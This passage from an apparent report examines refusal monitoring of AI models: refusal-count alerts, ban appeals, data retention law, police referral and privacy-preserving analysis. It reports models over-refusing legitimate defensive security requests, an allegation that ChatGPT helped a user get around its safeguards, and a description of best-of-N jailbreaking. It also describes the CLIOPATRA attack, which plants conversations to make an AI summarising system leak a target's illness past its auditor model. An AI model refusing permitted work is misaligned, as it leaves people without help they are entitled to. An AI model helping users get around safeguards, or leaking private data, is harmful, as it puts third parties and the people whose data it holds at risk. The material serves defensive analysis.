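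The third group resold access to Claude. Clio revealed suspicious traffic from several accounts, and the investigation confirmed the resale. The buyers could have been asking for anything, including homework help, so refusals would have been a poor way to detect the resale.

Anthropic chose to report these successes, and they don't show how often a suspicious cluster turns out to be innocent. Anthropic doesn't take automatic action against accounts on the basis of clusters alone. Clio ordinarily discards clusters that come from only a few accounts, which could hide a small group of resellers. Runs for safety work keep those clusters, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts.

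### Three refusals in a day

Security software more often looks for several refusals to the same user. Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic Advances LLM Security with Standardized Fields and Integrations*, from May 2024, includes an example query for companies that use models through Amazon Bedrock. It searches the past day's replies for the phrase "I cannot provide any information about" and lists every user with at least three matches. Elastic reasons that repeated refusals can reveal someone probing the model for confidential data, which a security team can investigate.

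The query would miss many refusals. It requires the stop reason "end_turn", so it leaves out responses that a classifier stopped. It also leaves out refusals that don't use the phrase it searches for. But it could list an airline customer who asked about the weather three times, if the assistant used that phrase.

Even with a perfect detector, the threshold would create a more basic problem. If a user sends *n* requests in a day and the system wrongly refuses each with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least three refusals is

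P(3 or more) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ − [*n*(*n* − 1) / 2] *p*²(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻²

The three subtracted terms are the chances of zero, one and two refusals. For a security researcher who makes 100 legitimate requests a day with a false-refusal rate of 3%, the result is

1 − 0.048 − 0.147 − 0.225 = 0.580

The researcher would appear on the list on about 58% of days. A colleague in accounts who makes ten requests a day with a false-refusal rate of 0.2% would reach three refusals on about one day in a million.

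In a company with 20 such researchers and 4,980 such colleagues, the rule would list about 12 researchers a day and almost never anyone else. Suppose the company also has one dishonest employee, whose requests get them listed once a month. Over 20 working days, the list would contain roughly 232 entries for researchers and one for the dishonest employee. A security team investigating each entry would soon start ignoring the list.

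The figures for the researcher are invented, but the difference between the two users is realistic. Borges, Price and Levinson (2026), security engineers at Scale AI, studied 2,390 real requests from a national competition in which college students defend computer networks. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, they report that models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. Models refused most often, 43.8% of the time, when asked for help with system hardening, which means fixing a computer's weaknesses before anyone exploits them. At that rate, a defender would be refused three times in about seven requests, on average.

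The models in that study date from 2024, and later ones may refuse defenders less often. But OpenAI still warns that its cybersecurity checks may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work, even for its newest cyber models. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this problem to policies that ban broad topics, and argues for weighing how much a request would help an attacker against how much it would help a defender. When a policy bans a whole topic, an alert that counts refusals will mostly flag people who work on that topic.

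### What happens when people try again

Refusals often aren't independent of each other, so the rule could list the colleague in accounts much more often than one day in a million. After a refusal, a user may reword a harmless request, and the system may refuse the new version for the same reason. With ten requests a day and a 0.2% chance of refusal for each, the colleague gets at least one refusal on about 2% of days. If one in ten of those refusals led to two unsuccessful rewordings, the rule would list the colleague on about 0.2% of days. Across 4,980 employees, that would be about ten people a day, almost as many as the researchers.

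Changing the threshold handles some users better and others worse. A rule that also required refusals to make up at least 20% of a user's requests would almost never list the researcher, who would need 20 refusals in a day. It would still list the colleague, who had three refusals in twelve requests, and it would miss a heavy user who sent a few dangerous requests among hundreds of ordinary ones. Counting all rewordings of a request as one refusal would take the colleague off the list, but it would also take off an attacker who kept rewording a single forbidden request, which is the behaviour Tenable considers most worth catching.

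The user's goal is more informative than any of these counts. An operator could record which staff are approved for security work, as OpenAI does with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which approves particular people or projects. Approval should explain some refusals without excusing all of them. If an approved researcher is refused a network scan three times, that is unremarkable, but three refused requests for colleagues' salaries are odd from anyone outside payroll.

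Tenable and HiddenLayer, which both sell refusal monitoring systems, make stronger claims for refusal alerts than this arithmetic supports. Tenable calls refusals the "smoke" before the fire and says its product lets a company identify exactly who is trying to get past a model's safeguards. *Enhancing AI Security with HiddenLayer's Refusal Detection* (Pearcy, 2025) describes refusal monitoring as an "early and high-accuracy warning system".

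The type of refusal matters. Tenable, for example, describes an "Empathy" refusal, in which the model kindly declines a risky request from a user who is in distress, perhaps suicidal, and may suggest professional help. If that refusal set off an insider-threat alert, a security team would learn about a colleague's crisis and might treat the colleague as a suspect. Tenable doesn't explain how its product handles these cases. An operator would do well to send them to someone trained to help rather than to the security queue.

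Elastic's later work is more cautious about false alarms. Elastic's *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected* (2024) raises an alert when a user has more than five high-confidence blocks from a content filter. It lists new model deployments and tests of compliance policies as known causes of false positives. In both cases the operator's own changes cause the refusals, but the alert appears under a user's name. A rule dated November 2026 and listed on the index site detection.fyi uses a trained refusal classifier as one of its four detectors, then has a language model discard likely false positives before anyone sees an alert. The classifier should catch more refusals than a search for a fixed phrase. The rule may still flag the security researcher, though, if the second model also mistakes the researcher's vocabulary for an attacker's.

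### From an alert to a ban

A false alarm takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time if a person reviews it first, but it can do the user much more harm if software acts on it. Microsoft lets authorised employees confirm or correct its automatic judgements about abusive patterns of use, except for customers it has exempted from human review. *Abuse Monitoring*, a mirrored copy of documentation for Microsoft's healthcare agent service, describes software that blocks a user automatically after several problematic prompts in a short period. The operator must enable filters for self-harm and violence, among others. The software might block a nurse mid-shift for asking several questions about overdoses, although the operator can see the prompts and lift the block.

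Appeals may not reliably measure such mistakes. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 10.6% of appeals therefore succeeded, and the overturned bans came to about 0.4% of all bans.

Neither percentage is an error rate for bans, because the number of appeals was only about 3.5% of the number of bans. If every ban that went unappealed was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the figure would be about 1.2 million. The first assumption is probably closer to the truth, since someone who runs thousands of spam accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm this. Anthropic may also have wrongly rejected some appeals.

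The figures are even weaker evidence about refusals. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported region, so a banned user may never have received a refusal. Most people who do receive one, rightly or wrongly, presumably keep their accounts and have no ban to appeal. In the search-engine case, each request from the banned accounts was acceptable on its own.

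To learn how reliable refusal alerts are, a company would have to count them separately from other alerts. It could record which investigations began with a refusal alert, which of those led to a ban, and which bans it later reversed. It would also need to review a random sample of the alerts it dismissed, since some of the users who triggered them may have been dangerous. In the most serious cases, the company may also have to decide whether to tell the police.

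## Privacy, retention and the law on keeping refused requests

An operator can trace refusals to a faulty instruction, and a provider can investigate a suspicious account, only if someone has kept the refused requests. The fourth premise is that companies can keep and read these records without unacceptable harm to users. That depends first on whether contracts and the law let a company store the requests, and for how long.

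### Why refused requests are sensitive

Models often refuse requests about health, sex, crime and self-harm, subjects that people also prefer to keep private. A refusal log can therefore hold much more private material than the same number of ordinary requests. Because the pharmacy's assistant refused so many questions about children's doses, a page of its refusal log would contain, on average, references to 25 times as many sick children as a page of its full log.

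A refusal also casts suspicion on the person who made the request. Someone who fears that a drink was spiked might ask which sedatives have no taste, and the record would look much like that of someone planning to spike one. In the earlier example of a general assistant, about half of all refusals were mistakes. If a company stores the category "cyber" next to an account number, an employer or a court could read it years later without the context that would clear the user.

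### What Anthropic keeps

Several retention periods can apply to the same request. The periods below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumer accounts, and *How long do you store my organization's data?*, which covers businesses.

| Data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary API prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days |
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
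| Consumer chats whose owner allows training | Up to 5 years in training systems, without identifying details |
| Conversations attached to feedback | 5 years |
| Flagged prompts and outputs | Up to 2 years |
| Classification scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |

According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the API doesn't keep the content of conversations by default, except for the company's most capable models, so the 30 days in the first row are best read as an upper limit. The same page states that if Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat, the company may keep it for up to two years, even if the customer's contract provides for zero data retention.

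Longer retention also increases the number of false refusals in storage. Suppose the general assistant receives its million requests every month, and the company flags every refusal. If it deletes flagged requests after 30 days, it holds about 4,975 false refusals at any moment. If it keeps them for two years, it holds 24 times as many, or about 119,400. If it keeps classification scores for seven years, it holds scores for about 418,000 false refusals.

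Flagged conversations are not necessarily refused ones. The longer retention periods apply when Anthropic's trust and safety systems flag a conversation as a violation of its usage policy, and neither retention page mentions refusals. The Dungeons & Dragons player whose combat statistics set off a classifier may have received a good answer, and Anthropic could still keep the chat for two years. The airline customer's question about the weather was refused, though it contained nothing that a safety system would be expected to flag. Requests that a classifier blocks probably count as flagged in many cases, but Anthropic doesn't state this. Users therefore can't tell how long Anthropic will keep a conversation from whether their request was refused.

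Flagged conversations also have fewer protections against use in training. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, reproduces a clause from Anthropic's consumer privacy policy. Under that clause, opting out of training doesn't cover conversations flagged for safety review. Anthropic uses them to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies or advance AI safety research, according to the clause. ConductAtlas found the same exception in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, had already recorded it when Anthropic began using consumer chats for training unless users objected.

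This could be a sensible use of the data, since a classifier that wrongly flags résumés needs examples of résumés to improve. But a consumer who opted out to keep a medical question private might lose that protection because a classifier wrongly flagged the question. Anthropic makes a stronger commitment to business customers, promising never to train on their retained API data without express permission.

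### Thirty days for the most capable models

Since 9 June 2026, customers with zero data retention have generally had to give it up to use Anthropic's most capable models, which the company calls Covered Models. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company or its cloud partner keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. The first Covered Models were Claude Mythos 5, open only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, which is generally available. Nothing changed for consumer accounts because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

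An organisation can turn on retention for a single workspace and keep zero data retention in the others. If the setting is wrong, the API returns a 400 error for requests to Fable 5, which an operator shouldn't log as a refusal.

Anthropic's reason for the change is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also cites the customers' own security. Thieves have stolen companies' access credentials, and requests made with them arrive under the victim's name. Comparing these requests with the victim's usual traffic may be the only way to detect the theft.

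By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The system deletes the data after 30 days unless a flag or a legal duty requires Anthropic to keep it longer. Customers cannot verify most of this themselves, although eligible organisations can obtain audit logs of access to their data.

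Many regulated businesses still objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its internal use of them. Companies told Anthropic that when another firm holds their data, they have to notify all their customers and update contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports, so a reviewer at Anthropic shouldn't read them.

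In September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Alerts then go to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to find staff to handle them.

"Drops" in Willing's title is too strong, because Anthropic's *Covered Models*, updated in November 2026, still gives 30 days as the default retention period. Until the new arrangement is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero data retention for a limited time, and only in their own internal business applications. A bank could use this for its analysts, but a public pharmacy assistant probably wouldn't qualify.

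### OpenAI, Google and Amazon

OpenAI is trying to detect the same kind of misuse without ending zero data retention. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company was testing a system in August 2026 that looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal instead of the text. For other API customers, OpenAI's 2025 documentation gave 30 days as the usual limit for keeping abuse-monitoring logs, and Google's gave 55 days for the Gemini API. Either company may have changed its terms since, so an operator should check them before making promises to its own customers.

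In May 2026, four Canadian privacy commissioners said that OpenAI had broken privacy laws while developing its early models. BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* reports that the company released ChatGPT without rules for deleting data. OpenAI has since committed to a formal retention policy.

Operators who buy the same Claude model through different cloud platforms may have to ask different companies what happened to a refused request. On Amazon Bedrock, retained data from Anthropic's Covered Models stays in Amazon's environment, and Amazon is the data processor, the company that handles the data for the customer. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic is the processor.

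### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to a refusal record if the record relates to an identifiable person. If a pharmacy replaces a customer's name with a pseudonym but can still link the two, the law still applies.

The GDPR assigns most duties to the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data. A "processor" handles the data on the controller's instructions. If the pharmacy serves customers in the EU, it is the controller of their chats and has to justify the log, tell customers about it and answer their requests about their data. The model's developer, or the cloud platform, is its processor. For consumer accounts, the developer is the controller.

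A processor that decides to use data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. A developer that keeps an operator's flagged conversations for two years to enforce its own usage policy is probably a controller in this sense. If so, the developer would need its own legal basis for keeping them, and an operator such as a pharmacy would have to warn its customers that the developer might also keep their messages.

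A controller needs one of six lawful bases. Customers can withdraw consent at any time, so a more practical basis for a log is "legitimate interests", which requires the company to name a real interest, show that it needs the data, and weigh that interest against the customers' rights. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* listed detecting misuse, doing research and improving products among the company's legitimate interests. The pharmacy has a real interest in fixing a prompt that turns parents away, but it would struggle to show that it needs to keep full conversations for five years, because it found the fault in one month's log.

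Under purpose limitation, a company must specify its purpose when it collects data and can't later use the data for an incompatible purpose. A pharmacy that kept refused requests so it could debug its assistant couldn't give them to its marketing department to advertise remedies for embarrassing conditions. The company must also collect no more data than it needs (data minimisation) and delete the data when the purpose ends (storage limitation). The pharmacy needed one month's requests to find the fault and another month's to test the new clause, so it could defend keeping the text for about two months. It could keep the total numbers of refusals indefinitely if they no longer identified anyone.

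To handle data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion or political opinions, a company must meet a further condition from a separate list, which doesn't include legitimate interests. In the *Lindenapotheke* case of 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that the details customers enter when ordering medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even if the medicine doesn't need a prescription. A question about fever syrup for a four-year-old is very likely health data too. The pharmacy would probably need explicit consent to log it, and customers would have to be able to refuse and still use the chat.

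Developers of general assistants have a harder problem because they can't predict which users will mention an illness. Filtering such messages out of the log would reduce the legal risk but also remove many of the false refusals that developers keep the log to find.

The rules for data about criminal convictions and offences are stricter still. A company may process such data only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. It is less settled whether this covers a private company's suspicion that someone has committed an offence. The wording of the record could make a difference. A record that describes a program's output, such as "the classifier returned 'cyber'", is legally safer than one that accuses someone of a crime, such as "the user attempted a cyberattack". It is also more accurate, because classifiers often flag legitimate security work.

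Customers have a right to a copy of their personal data, which probably includes any labels attached to their requests. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a script are the candidate's personal data, and a reviewer's note that a question "looks malicious" is similar. Customers can also ask a company to erase data it no longer needs, or object to processing based on legitimate interests. An attacker couldn't necessarily use these rights to erase evidence, because they have limits. For example, a company can keep data it needs for a legal claim.

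The GDPR does not make storing refused requests illegal in itself. It protects personal data rather than business secrets, and it allows storage that has a proper basis. Willing reports that storing proprietary data would violate GDPR requirements for regulated firms, but duties of confidentiality and existing contracts may have been the larger obstacle for many of them.

### Logs that the EU AI Act requires

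The EU AI Act sets a minimum retention period for some logs, whereas the GDPR limits how long a company may keep them. The minimum applies to high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. These systems must be able to record events automatically. The company that puts such a system on the market and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

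Suppose a software firm builds a job-applicant screening tool on a Claude model and sells it to a recruitment agency. The firm is an operator in the sense used here, but the AI Act would normally treat it as the "provider" of the high-risk system and the agency as the "deployer". Anthropic supplies only the general-purpose model, for which the Act has separate rules. The firm and the agency couldn't rely on Anthropic's copy of the logs, which Anthropic might delete after 30 days.

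The logging rules don't mention refusals specifically, but if the tool declined to assess some applicants, the firm would find it hard to justify leaving that out of a log meant to reveal risks. It could record the time, the model version and the outcome without copying the whole application, which would also help it comply with the GDPR.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The pharmacy's assistant probably isn't high-risk, so the six-month minimum wouldn't give the pharmacy a reason to keep its refusals longer.

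### When a court wants the logs

Courts can override a company's deletion schedule. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their work to train its models. In May 2025 a judge in that case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, whose conversations it didn't store. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September.

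The publishers then asked to see 120 million of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI had preserved. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed on 20 million, but OpenAI later proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. A magistrate judge rejected the proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. The court found that the other conversations were also relevant because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with the original works.

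Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests. He thought three measures protected those interests well enough: the reduction to 20 million logs, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting the use of the material. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phone calls were secretly recorded, because the users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI.

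The case is about copyright, but the sample presumably includes refused requests on every subject. If 1% of the conversations contained a refusal, the publishers' lawyers would receive 200,000 conversations with refusals. Removing names and addresses gives less protection to someone who described a rare illness or an unusual job.

OpenAI has since faced the opposite complaint, with the publishers asking the court in July 2026 to punish it for allegedly deleting conversation logs (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denied violating a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). In early November, the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide the main issues without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). A company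 in litigation can thus get into trouble for following its ordinary deletion policy, even if its users would have preferred deletion.

### When to tell the police

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. In June 2025, an automated review had flagged messages on her ChatGPT account that referred to gun violence. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that OpenAI employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but decided against it and banned the account. She later used a second account. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) explains that OpenAI had concluded that her activity didn't meet its standard of an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

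OpenAI noticed the account because of a flag. A refusal log might have added little if, as a magazine alleges, ChatGPT answered the user's questions about violence and helped her get around its safeguards. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) summarises the allegation.

Victims' families, survivors, the province and the school district have sued OpenAI. They allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in California to dismiss 41 lawsuits. OpenAI argues that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, and that the company had no duty to alert the police. Under California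 law, licensed psychotherapists have a duty to protect third parties, but OpenAI says that neither the company nor ChatGPT is one.

OpenAI has nevertheless changed its practice. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, notes that the company told Canadian ministers it would refer the same account to the police under its revised protocol if it found it today. The office of Canada's AI minister, quoted in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, said OpenAI is now in direct contact with the national police's cybercrime centre and has reviewed past cases. The office also said it was too early to call these steps sufficient.

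A lower threshold for referring users to the police would catch more attackers, but the number of innocent people exposed to investigation could grow much faster. Suppose a company reviews 100,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. With a strict threshold, it refers five of the ten and 0.1% of the others, or about 100 people. With a loose one, it refers nine of the ten and 5% of the others, or about 5,000 people. The loose threshold leads the police to four more attackers and about 4,900 more innocent people, and the share of referrals that are correct falls from one in 21 to about one in 557.

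Someone who lost a child in an attack might reasonably accept the loose threshold anyway. But police who receive 5,000 reports can't investigate each as carefully as they would 100, so they might still miss some of the four extra attackers. These figures are invented, and the public would need to see the real ones to judge whether the trade is worthwhile.

Geist opposes a legal duty to report at a lower threshold. He argues that it would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that the same reasoning would extend to email and stored documents, since technology companies handle nearly everything people write. He would judge a company by its procedures and whether it followed them, and he wants those procedures to be far more transparent. Bruno, a cybersecurity expert, is more willing to regulate, but he warns that a rule to report every disturbing conversation would threaten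 privacy and overwhelm the police. Both object to a threshold that outsiders can't examine.

Canada's proposed digital safety law, Bill C-34, would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful output and to have crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. These requirements don't amount to a duty to report users to the police. A parliamentary committee was still studying the bill on 19 November 2026, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

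The lawsuits also led to a dispute over who may read Van Rootselaar's conversations. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share them with the government (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce records, and OpenAI challenged that order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

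On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the material in the California case secret. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) lists the company's three arguments about the Canadian police investigation, a US law on stored communications, and privacy in British Columbia. Corley noted that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy. She allowed OpenAI to hide only one name and any practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons, and told the parties to work out which parts of the full chat records they could redact.

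The copyright plaintiffs received their logs under restrictions and without names, but much of the material in the Tumbler Ridge case will be public. Few users will ever be at the centre of a mass-murder case, so the ruling is a poor guide to what would happen to an ordinary refused request. It still means that a company can't promise users that their stored conversations will stay private.

### Should companies keep the text?

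Retention can help people who have done nothing wrong. Without a log, the pharmacy would never have learned that its assistant was turning parents away. A user banned by mistake may need the stored conversation to win an appeal, and a bank whose access key has been stolen may need a month of traffic to prove the theft. Quick deletion can also protect a company by removing evidence that the people it harmed could use. If OpenAI had kept nothing, the families in Tumbler Ridge would have had much less evidence of what the company knew.

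Opponents can still argue that no company can guarantee how others will use the text later. Conversations with people who wanted help have been used to train safety classifiers or given to lawyers in a copyright case. Access controls can keep out a curious employee, but a judge can still order a company to produce anything it has kept. If false refusals are common, long retention also mostly affects innocent people. Some may avoid asking about an illness or thoughts of self-harm because they expect a record, and the logs won't capture that effect.

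Neither side has much data. Anthropic reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" but doesn't say how many attacks it found only because it had kept the text. Geist's warning about surveillance is plausible, but it rests on argument rather than measurements of how users behave.

The business customers who objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule generally accepted that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Many wanted control of the data, and several praised the new arrangement because it keeps the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. They seem to have objected less to storage than to Anthropic holding the data. Anthropic doesn't offer this arrangement to people with free consumer accounts, who have to trust the company, its reviewers and any court that can give it orders.

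The other real disagreement is over how long to keep flagged text. A provider could help settle it by publishing the age of the oldest message it needed in each serious case it uncovered. If nearly all those messages were less than 30 days old, detection would be a poor reason to keep flagged text for two years. If some campaigns unfolded over many months, the 30-day window would be too short to catch them. The pharmacy can delete its own refused requests after two months without waiting for that evidence.

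## Ways to analyse refusals without exposing users

The pharmacy keeps its refused requests for two months, and someone has to learn from them in that time. An analyst could read all 600, but the parents who wrote them probably didn't expect a stranger to do so. The fourth premise also requires that companies can study refusal records safely and still find the faults. This is difficult because a protection that hides a detail from a snoop often hides it from the analyst too.

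### Summaries instead of conversations

Anthropic's Clio protects privacy in four layers. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to omit private details. Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. The model that describes the remaining clusters has the same instructions, and an auditor model removes any description that still contains private details. Tamkin and colleagues used layers because they found it difficult to apply a mathematical privacy guarantee to free text.

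The researchers tested the layers on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. A model scored the text at each stage from 1 (identifies one person) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which they considered unacceptable. After the summary step, this fell to about 1.5%. All cluster descriptions scored above 3, and ordinary analysts see only these descriptions.

The 1.5% figure for private summaries is rough, because the scoring model was wrong on a similar share (2%) of 1,237 deliberately difficult test examples.

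Summaries also remove wording that an analyst may need. "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?" might become "the user asked how to defeat an opponent in a video game". The analyst would see a harmless topic with a high refusal rate, but not the word "kill", which caused the refusals. Clio's instructions also exclude proper nouns, so a pharmacy couldn't learn from the summaries that its filter was reacting to one brand of cough medicine.

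Anthropic's published Clio research excludes business customers. That protects their data, but a fault in an operator's system prompt can't appear in the research, so the operator has to look for it in its own log.

### The exception for safety work

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it keeps the small clusters, skips the final audit, and lets a few authorised staff link the results to accounts.

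These runs can cover many harmless users. Before the 2024 US elections, a Claude model picked out conversations even loosely related to US politics or voting, and Anthropic ran Clio on them. Some clusters included people asking how the political system works. Other clusters led Anthropic to do further runs and some manual review, and to remove accounts. The published privacy scores are for Clio with all its layers on, so they provide little evidence about privacy in the runs where a suspicious-looking refusal is most likely to get attention.

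### An attack on the summaries

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on ordinary conversations, with no one trying to defeat it. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical conversations with about 1,000 real ones from a public collection. Their attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations designed to join the target's cluster and make the cluster's description reveal the target's illness.

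When Claude models ran the system, the attacker named the illness for 17% of targets and was right every time. With Qwen models, the attacker named an illness for 65% and was nearly always right. The audit layer did not help. In a further test, the auditor passed all 163 cluster descriptions that revealed the illness, giving more than half of them the top score. Its stated reason was that an age, a gender and an illness were too general to identify anyone, which is wrong if the reader already knows the person's age and gender and is looking for the illness.

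The attack worked less well on larger collections. Against Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded with 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

Anthropic considers such planting possible but impractical. An attacker wouldn't know in advance which weeks a study would cover, and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling from a huge volume of traffic. The company also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from clusters it was about to publish, and they couldn't. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit doesn't rule out their attack, because outside researchers or their acquaintances could learn a study's design beforehand. (Kairouz also helped to build Urania, a rival system described below.)

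Anthropic is probably right about its own very large samples. The pharmacy is an easier target because it analyses all 20,000 of its requests and anyone can open its chat. Its simplest defence is to keep the cluster descriptions inside the company, where an outside attacker can't read them.

### Minimum group sizes

A minimum group size hides people with unusual requests from anyone who sees the results, but it also hides unusual faults. Suppose a small veterinary practice's assistant refuses 40 pet owners who ask about worming tablets. If the model's developer reports only groups of at least 1,000 users, these refusals won't appear in the results. The developer could pool the 40 owners with 1,960 people who asked other operators' assistants the same thing and got an answer. That group would be large enough to report, but its refusal rate would be an unremarkable 2%.

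Minimums hinder the search for faulty system prompts more than the search for faults in the model, because a bad line in one prompt affects only that operator's customers, while a fault in the model affects every operator's.

Anthropic doesn't publish its minimum. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's research on ChatGPT use published only results aggregated across 100 users. Anthropic said it would raise its minimums "substantially" for future studies because the Imperial College auditors had recognised a popular open-source project from one cluster's description. Higher minimums will protect users better but make small faults harder to see. For example, the pharmacy's 240 questions about children's doses could meet a minimum of 100 users, but not one of 1,000.

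A minimum can also fail to hide a small count. If the pharmacy reported 600 refusals in total and listed categories that added up to 597, anyone could work out that the missing category contained three. Anthropic acknowledges that readers can sometimes work out hidden counts by elimination, but treats this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

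### Adding noise to the counts

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result, whatever else they already know. It works by adding randomness. Take two logs, *x* and *x*′, that are identical except that one has an extra record. A procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

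The privacy parameter ε limits how much one record can change the odds of any result, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. The term δ is a small allowance for cases that exceed this limit, and the simplest methods set it to zero.

Suppose a count is published with differential privacy at ε = 0.5, and each customer adds at most one refusal to it. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with a particular customer's refusal in the log as without it. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the log contained that customer's refusal could become at most 62% sure after seeing the count.

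The usual method for a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is the most that one customer can change the count, divided by ε:

scale = 1 / 0.5 = 2

standard deviation = √2 × 2 ≈ 2.8

About 95% of the time, the noise is no larger than 6 in either direction. The pharmacy's 180 refusals would come out between roughly 174 and 186, which wouldn't change anyone's conclusion. A true count of 3 could come out anywhere from −3 to 9. It has an 11% chance of coming out at zero or less, and a group with no refusals has the same chance of appearing to have at least three.

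With noise added, the veterinary practice's 40 refusals would be reported as a number between 34 and 46, so the fault would still be visible, whereas a minimum of 1,000 users would hide it. But if one customer could add ten refusals, the noise would have to be ten times as large, with a standard deviation of 28. A company would normally limit how many refusals it counts from each customer instead, which also stops persistent users from dominating the count.

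Each new release weakens the privacy guarantee. If the pharmacy published a count every week with ε at 0.5, the total ε for a customer who had a request refused every week could reach 26 in a year, which is very weak protection.

### Differential privacy for conversations

Discovering a group of refusals privately, such as those about children's doses, is much harder than counting them once somebody knows the group exists. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that attempts this discovery. The system summarises conversations and turns the summaries into points in space, much as Clio does, but it adds noise when it chooses the cluster centres and when it counts each cluster's members. It drops clusters whose noisy count is too low. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200, and the system counts the keywords,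 again adding noise. The model that writes the cluster's description receives only the most common keywords, not the conversations.

The researchers ran Urania and a simplified, non-private version of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how many of the topics found by the Clio version Urania also found. Each total ε below is the sum of the values set for the individual steps.

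| Setting | Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
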